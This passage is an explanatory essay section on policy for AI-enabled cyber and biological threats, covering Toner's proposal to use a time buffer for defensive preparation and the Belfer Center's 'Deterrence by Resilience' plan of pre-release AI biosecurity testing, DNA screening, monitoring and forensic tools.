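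Measures that work against many pathogens are especially valuable during a buffer. Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and expanding disease monitoring. She says she isn't an expert in biosecurity and offers the list only as a sketch.

Extra time to prepare also helps only if people use it, and Hong Kong wasted much of the time it had to vaccinate its oldest residents. In the nearly eight months after Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, developers patched about one in eight of the flaws the company had identified in open-source software. At that pace, patching the rest would take another four to five years, though the pace may well improve.

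Toner admits that very fast AI progress could defeat her strategy, especially if several new threats appeared at once. Suppose countering a threat takes 10 months and the buffer is 12 months. A single threat would be countered in time. But if two arrive together and the same people have to deal with them one after the other, countering both takes 20 months, leaving eight months of exposure to the second. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in public use much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all.

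She doesn't extend the argument to losing control of AI systems. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals misuse, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

### Deterrence by resilience

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, is the fullest attempt to combine prevention with adaptation. It treats prevention as one part of a strategy against biological threats. It argues that attackers have the advantage in biology and that relying on prevention alone is unrealistic. It still calls for compulsory biosecurity tests before companies release advanced AI models, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and safety rules for every laboratory in proportion to its risk.

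For outbreaks that happen anyway, they propose a nationwide monitoring system, clinical trial contracts that hospitals agree to in advance, and a reserve of private biotechnology capacity for emergencies. They model the reserve on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which lets the US military call on commercial airliners. In the exposure model, these measures shorten the response time, while the tests and screening make an attack less likely or delay it.

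They also expect resilience to discourage attacks, because a biological weapon is less attractive if it is likely to do little damage. Threats of retaliation work badly when nobody can tell who was responsible, or even whether an outbreak was deliberate. The unresolved origin of COVID-19 shows how hard it can be to determine where an outbreak came from. They therefore recommend better forensic tools, including a reference library of the traces that genetic engineering leaves behind.

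Deterrence is the least certain part of this plan. It can't prevent a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident, and it may not work on a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The preparations would still save lives if deterrence failed. But many of them need new laws or reliable long-term funding from Congress, and Kapoor and Narayanan say the United States does this kind of ordinary policymaking badly.
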